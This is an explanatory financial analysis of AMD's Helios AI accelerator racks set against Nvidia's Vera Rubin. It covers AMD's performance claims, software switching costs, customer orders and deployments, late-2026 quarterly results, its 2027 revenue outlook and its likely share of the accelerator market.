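AMD's customers plan to buy up to 14 gigawatts of its GPUs, but in November 2026 they were running only their first Helios racks. If AMD meets its outlook for 2027, it will have roughly 9% of the accelerator market that year, up from about 3.5% in 2025. That would make AMD a serious rival to Nvidia, though it would be weak evidence that the whole market will reach $1.5 trillion.

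### Helios against Nvidia's Vera Rubin

Helios has 72 GPUs and 18 CPUs. It can reach 2.9 exaflops, or 2.9 billion billion calculations a second, using numbers stored in four bits (a format called FP4). These numbers are less precise than longer ones, but they take up little memory and are often good enough for inference.

Helios competes most directly with Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, which also has 72 GPUs. When it launched Helios in July 2026, AMD (2026) claimed these advantages over the Nvidia rack:

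| Measure | Helios advantage | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Peak FP4 speed | 15% | AMD's calculation of theoretical maximums |
| Memory capacity | 50% | published specifications |
| Memory bandwidth | 6% | published specifications |
| Network bandwidth between racks | 50% | published specifications |
| Tokens per dollar | up to 30% | AMD's estimate for one model |

AMD didn't get any of these figures by running the two racks side by side. The memory claim is still easy to check, and TBR gives the totals as 31 terabytes for Helios and 20.7 for Vera Rubin. Suppose a model takes up one terabyte and each user's conversation needs another 10 gigabytes for saved calculations. Helios has room for about 3,000 conversations and Vera Rubin for about 1,970. But a GPU has to read from memory for every token it writes, and Helios can read only 6% faster. Helios could therefore hold about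 50% more conversations, but it couldn't answer them all as quickly as Vera Rubin answers its smaller number.

The tokens-per-dollar claim matters most to buyers but has the weakest support. AMD estimated how fast each rack would run Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model, and divided the result by its own projection of hourly GPU prices. Nvidia could erase a 30% advantage by cutting its price 23%.

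In July, Su called Helios "simply the best AI rack in the world," according to Futurum Group. In November, Kovar reported, she told analysts that AMD was seeing "very strong performance" at the first customers. Both judgments come from the seller, and a test by an outside laboratory would be much better evidence if it ran the same models on Helios and a competing rack and compared the results at the prices customers actually pay.

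### Software and Nvidia's head start

A faster rack helps customers only if their programs run well on it. Nvidia introduced CUDA, its platform for programming GPUs, in 2007, and developers have since tuned a lot of AI software for it. AMD's equivalent is ROCm. Nvidia also made more than three-quarters of accelerator sales in 2025, so most customers already have Nvidia racks and engineers who know how to run them.

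Poor software could easily cancel most of AMD's claimed price advantage. If Helios offers 30% more tokens per dollar by AMD's estimate, but a customer's programs get 20% less performance from it than AMD assumed, the real advantage is only 4% (1.3 × 0.8 = 1.04).

The cost of switching to AMD matters much more to small buyers than to large ones. Suppose moving a company's models to AMD takes 20 engineers six months, at $500,000 a year each. That costs $5 million, about as much as a Helios rack, so it would roughly double the bill for a company buying one rack. For a company buying a gigawatt of racks (about 4,000, for $21 billion), it would add around 0.02%. This helps explain why a handful of very large companies account for AMD's announced Helios orders.

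AMD responds that the software gap is closing, partly because AI can now do much of the work. On the November call, as translated by Eastmoney, Su said that ROCm 10, the newest version, starts large groups of GPUs faster and handles faults better during long jobs. It also includes an AI tool that finds and fixes slow code, which she said reduces weeks of engineering to hours. She said an Anthropic engineer used Claude to get Anthropic's latest model running on AMD's older MI355X racks in a weekend. AMD is also working with OpenAI on Triton, a programming framework that makes it easier to use the same code on different makers' GPUs.

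The Anthropic example is encouraging, though it comes from AMD and concerns one customer with exceptional engineers. Easier switching would also help AMD win customers from Nvidia without helping it keep them. If an engineer with an AI model can move software from Nvidia to AMD in a weekend, other engineers can presumably move it from AMD to Google's TPU or a company's own chip.

The growth of inference should help AMD more reliably than the growth of training. A developer that serves one model to millions of people can tune a fairly small amount of code and run it on thousands of racks. Researchers who train new models change their code all the time, so they depend more on software that works without tuning. Oracle has a similar problem because it rents GPUs to many companies that run their own programs.

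### Orders, first racks and large-scale use

A customer can agree to buy a gigawatt of GPUs years before it runs them. Manufacturers must first build and ship the racks, and the customer must then install and test them. Large-scale use begins only when thousands of racks work together reliably.

In November 2025, AMD promised Helios from the third quarter of 2026. It met that date, starting volume shipments in September, the last month of the quarter. By the November 2026 call, all five customers AMD has named were running their own models on Helios racks. The table separates these first racks from what each customer has ordered or plans to use.

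| Customer | Ordered or planned | Shipped and installed by early November 2026 | Large-scale use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | up to 6 GW | first racks | growing from late 2026 through 2027 |
| Meta | up to 6 GW, of which the first is binding | first racks, still in testing | planned |
| Anthropic | up to 2 GW | first racks | first gigawatt to begin in the first half of 2027 |
| Oracle | 50,000 GPUs at first, about 0.17 GW | first racks | initial deployment due to start in the third quarter of 2026 |
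| Microsoft | deployment on its Azure cloud | first racks | planned |

Reports about Meta's racks seem to conflict. *AMD earnings* (Dina, 2026) reported that Meta announced in late October that its racks were running, in the same week that AMD agreed to invest $1 billion in the company. A few days later, *AMD, 데이터센터 매출 97%↑* (박 [Park], 2026) cited Reuters as reporting that Meta was testing early systems. Both can be true, since a company tests new racks by running its real models on them before it installs hundreds more. *AMD beats expectations as agentic AI sparks its data center revenue growth* (Wheatley, 2026) called Meta's racks "Helion", the name of AMD's CPU-based design, almost certainly by mistake.

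Anthropic's racks are also an early installation that comes before its main order. Futurum's *AMD Q2 FY 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic plans to install up to 2 gigawatts and expects to begin the first gigawatt in the first half of 2027. That may start with a few hundred racks, with the rest arriving over many months.

Oracle's first order is small by comparison. Zacks, an investment research firm, put it at 50,000 GPUs, which would fill about 700 racks. GamesBeat's *AMD CEO says data center revenue more than doubled year-over-year* covered the August call on which AMD said that Microsoft would deploy Helios at scale, but "at scale" could mean anything from a few hundred racks to a gigawatt.

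The amounts in the three largest orders are maximums, stated as "up to." The warrants give Meta and OpenAI a reason to buy all six gigawatts, but either could stop earlier and give up the remaining shares. AMD told investors in May that Meta's purchases will extend over several generations of products and include a custom GPU. AMD plans to launch the next generation, the MI500, in 2027. It can therefore win only the first part of these orders with Helios, and has to match Nvidia again with each new generation to win the rest.

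Customers plan to install about 3 gigawatts of AMD's GPUs in 2027, according to an analyst's question on the November call. Su didn't dispute the figure in the answer Kovar reported. Three gigawatts would cover the first gigawatt each for OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, but leave nothing for Oracle or Microsoft. So either some of that first capacity will arrive in 2026, or at least one customer won't finish installing its first gigawatt until 2028.

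### Results for the third quarter of 2026

AMD's results show that its data center business is growing quickly, but very little of the revenue so far can have come from Helios. The table gives July to September figures from 凤凰网's *AMD第三季度营收133.8亿美元同比增45%，数据中心营收增97%* (2026).

| Business | Revenue | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Data center | $8.5 billion | up 97% |
| PC chips | $2.9 billion | up 7% |
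| Gaming | $0.8 billion | down 40% |
| Embedded chips | $1.1 billion | up 29% |
| Total | $13.4 billion | up 45% |

The data center business's operating profit rose to $2.9 billion, from $1.1 billion a year earlier. But Dina reported that AMD's free cash flow fell by almost two-thirds. One reason is that AMD is building up stock for the Helios launch. Its inventory reached $11.5 billion, about one and a half times the cost of everything it expects to sell in the fourth quarter. Holding that much stock is sensible if customers take the racks on schedule, but if their buildings or power connections are late, AMD will be left with expensive chips that lose value as newer ones appear.

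AMD expects fourth-quarter revenue of about $17 billion, plus or minus 3%. Intel expects $15 billion to $16 billion, so AMD would outsell it for the first time. AMD also expects accelerators to bring in more than server CPUs that quarter, which allows a rough estimate of Helios's growth. If the PC, gaming and embedded businesses again take in about $4.8 billion, data centers would bring in the remaining $12.2 billion, with more than half, or over $6.1 billion, coming from accelerators. Accelerators brought in $2.8 billion in the second quarter, according to Sharma (2026) in *AMD postQ*.

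This growth is lowering AMD's margins. The company expects a fourth-quarter gross margin of 55%, down from 56%. SentiSense reported that management had warned in September that limited supply and the cost of starting MI450 production could hold margins down for a while.

### The outlook for 2027

AMD expects its total revenue to grow more than 80% in 2027 and its server CPU revenue to about double. It hasn't published a forecast for accelerators alone. The best available figure comes from SentiSense, which reported that AMD told investors at Citi's investor conference to expect about $70 billion of data center revenue in 2027, including GPU revenue in the "low $40 billions". AllMind AI's *Q2 2026 Advanced Micro Devices Inc Earnings Call* (2026) dates the conference to 8 September.

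SentiSense's article presented AMD's July market forecasts as new, so its other numbers need a check. AMD's November outlook provides one:

1. AMD's revenue for 2026 should be about $52 billion, if the fourth quarter goes as planned. Growth of 80% would bring it to $94 billion in 2027.
2. AMD expects data centers to supply more than 80% of that, as EconoTimes' *AMD Projects Data Center Above 80% of Revenue in 2027* (2026) reported. That is at least $75 billion.
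3. Server CPUs should bring in about $19 billion in 2026. Doubling that gives $38 billion.
4. At least $37 billion remains for accelerators.

Both of AMD's 80% figures are minimums. If revenue grew 90% and data centers supplied 82% of it, accelerators would bring in about $43 billion. The Citi conference figure therefore fits AMD's later outlook. It also fits Su's August comment, which DIGITIMES's *AMD says US$30 billion estimate for 2027 Instinct revenue* (2026) reported, that a $30 billion estimate was "probably too low".

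AMD would still have to nearly triple its accelerator sales in one year. Management acknowledged in November that demand exceeded supply even with the extra supply AMD has secured, according to Eastmoney's summary of the call. AMD can meet its forecast even if it turns away some orders, but a delay at one memory or packaging supplier would leave it with fewer racks to sell.

### AMD's share of the accelerator market

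The next table compares AMD's accelerator revenue with the steady path to $1.5 trillion. Its 2026 figure is the $15 billion that analysts expected in March (S&P Global, 2026). The analysts expected growth of 114%, which implies revenue of $7 billion in 2025, the same as the earlier estimate.

| Year | AMD's accelerator revenue | Market on the steady path | AMD's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | about $7 billion | $200 billion | 3.5% |
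| 2026 | about $15 billion | $299 billion | 5% |
| 2027 | about $42 billion | $448 billion | 9.4% |

The March estimate for 2026 still looks reasonable. AMD's accelerators brought in $2.8 billion in the second quarter and at most $4.3 billion in the third, and should bring in a little over $6 billion in the fourth. That makes about $13 billion without the first quarter.

AMD said in November 2025 that it saw a "very clear path" to a double-digit share of the market. On the steady path, it would need $45 billion of accelerator revenue in 2027 to reach 10%, slightly more than the $42 billion it forecasts. If the market instead follows the slowing path described earlier, it will reach $594 billion in 2027, and AMD's $42 billion would be only 7% of the total.

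AMD's known orders would not keep its market share at 10% through 2030. If customers install 3 gigawatts in 2027 and AMD earns $42 billion from them, it earns about $14 billion per gigawatt. Full racks sell for about $21 billion per gigawatt, but AMD doesn't receive all of that. At $14 billion per gigawatt, the 14 gigawatts planned by OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic would bring in $196 billion over several years. On the steady path, 10% of the market from 2027 through 2030 would be about $362 billion. AMD would need to get roughly $166 billion more from Microsoft, Oracle and new customers, or by charging more per gigawatt for later generations.

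That target is demanding but not absurd, because most buyers haven't yet placed their orders for 2029 and 2030. Reliable Helios racks in 2027 would help AMD win those orders, while repeated faults or late deliveries would hurt it just when customers were choosing their next systems.

### Why AMD's success doesn't settle the market's size

The table shows what AMD would earn from accelerators in 2030 at three market sizes and three shares.

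| Market in 2030 | 5% share | 10% share | 15% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $750 billion | $38 billion | $75 billion | $113 billion |
| $1 trillion | $50 billion | $100 billion | $150 billion |
| $1.5 trillion | $75 billion | $150 billion | $225 billion |

AMD's revenue would be $150 billion with 10% of the $1.5 trillion market Su forecast or with 15% of a $1 trillion market. In the second case, shareholders could be delighted with AMD's results even though Su's market forecast had been far too high.

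Even a very strong 2027 for AMD would not show whether the market forecast is right. Under AMD's outlook, its accelerator sales would rise by about $27 billion that year, while the whole market would grow by $149 billion on the steady path. AMD would contribute 18% of that growth, and Nvidia and the makers of custom chips would have to contribute the rest. AMD could also gain all $27 billion by taking orders from Nvidia in a market that didn't grow. OpenAI, for instance, buys GPUs from AMD while developing its own accelerators, and may order fewer of one if it orders more of the other. Testing the market forecast therefore requires adding up the sales of all the main suppliers.

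While accelerators are scarce, customers who can't get enough from Nvidia have a good reason to try AMD, so a booming market helps AMD gain share. The effect of a slump is less clear. Customers might drop AMD first, because more of their software works well on Nvidia's GPUs. But a second supplier is useful in price negotiations. A company that spends $20 billion a year with Nvidia would save $1 billion if the threat of moving to AMD won it a 5% discount. Large buyers might therefore keep ordering from AMD while cutting their total spending, and AMD's sales could keep rising for a time in a shrinking market.
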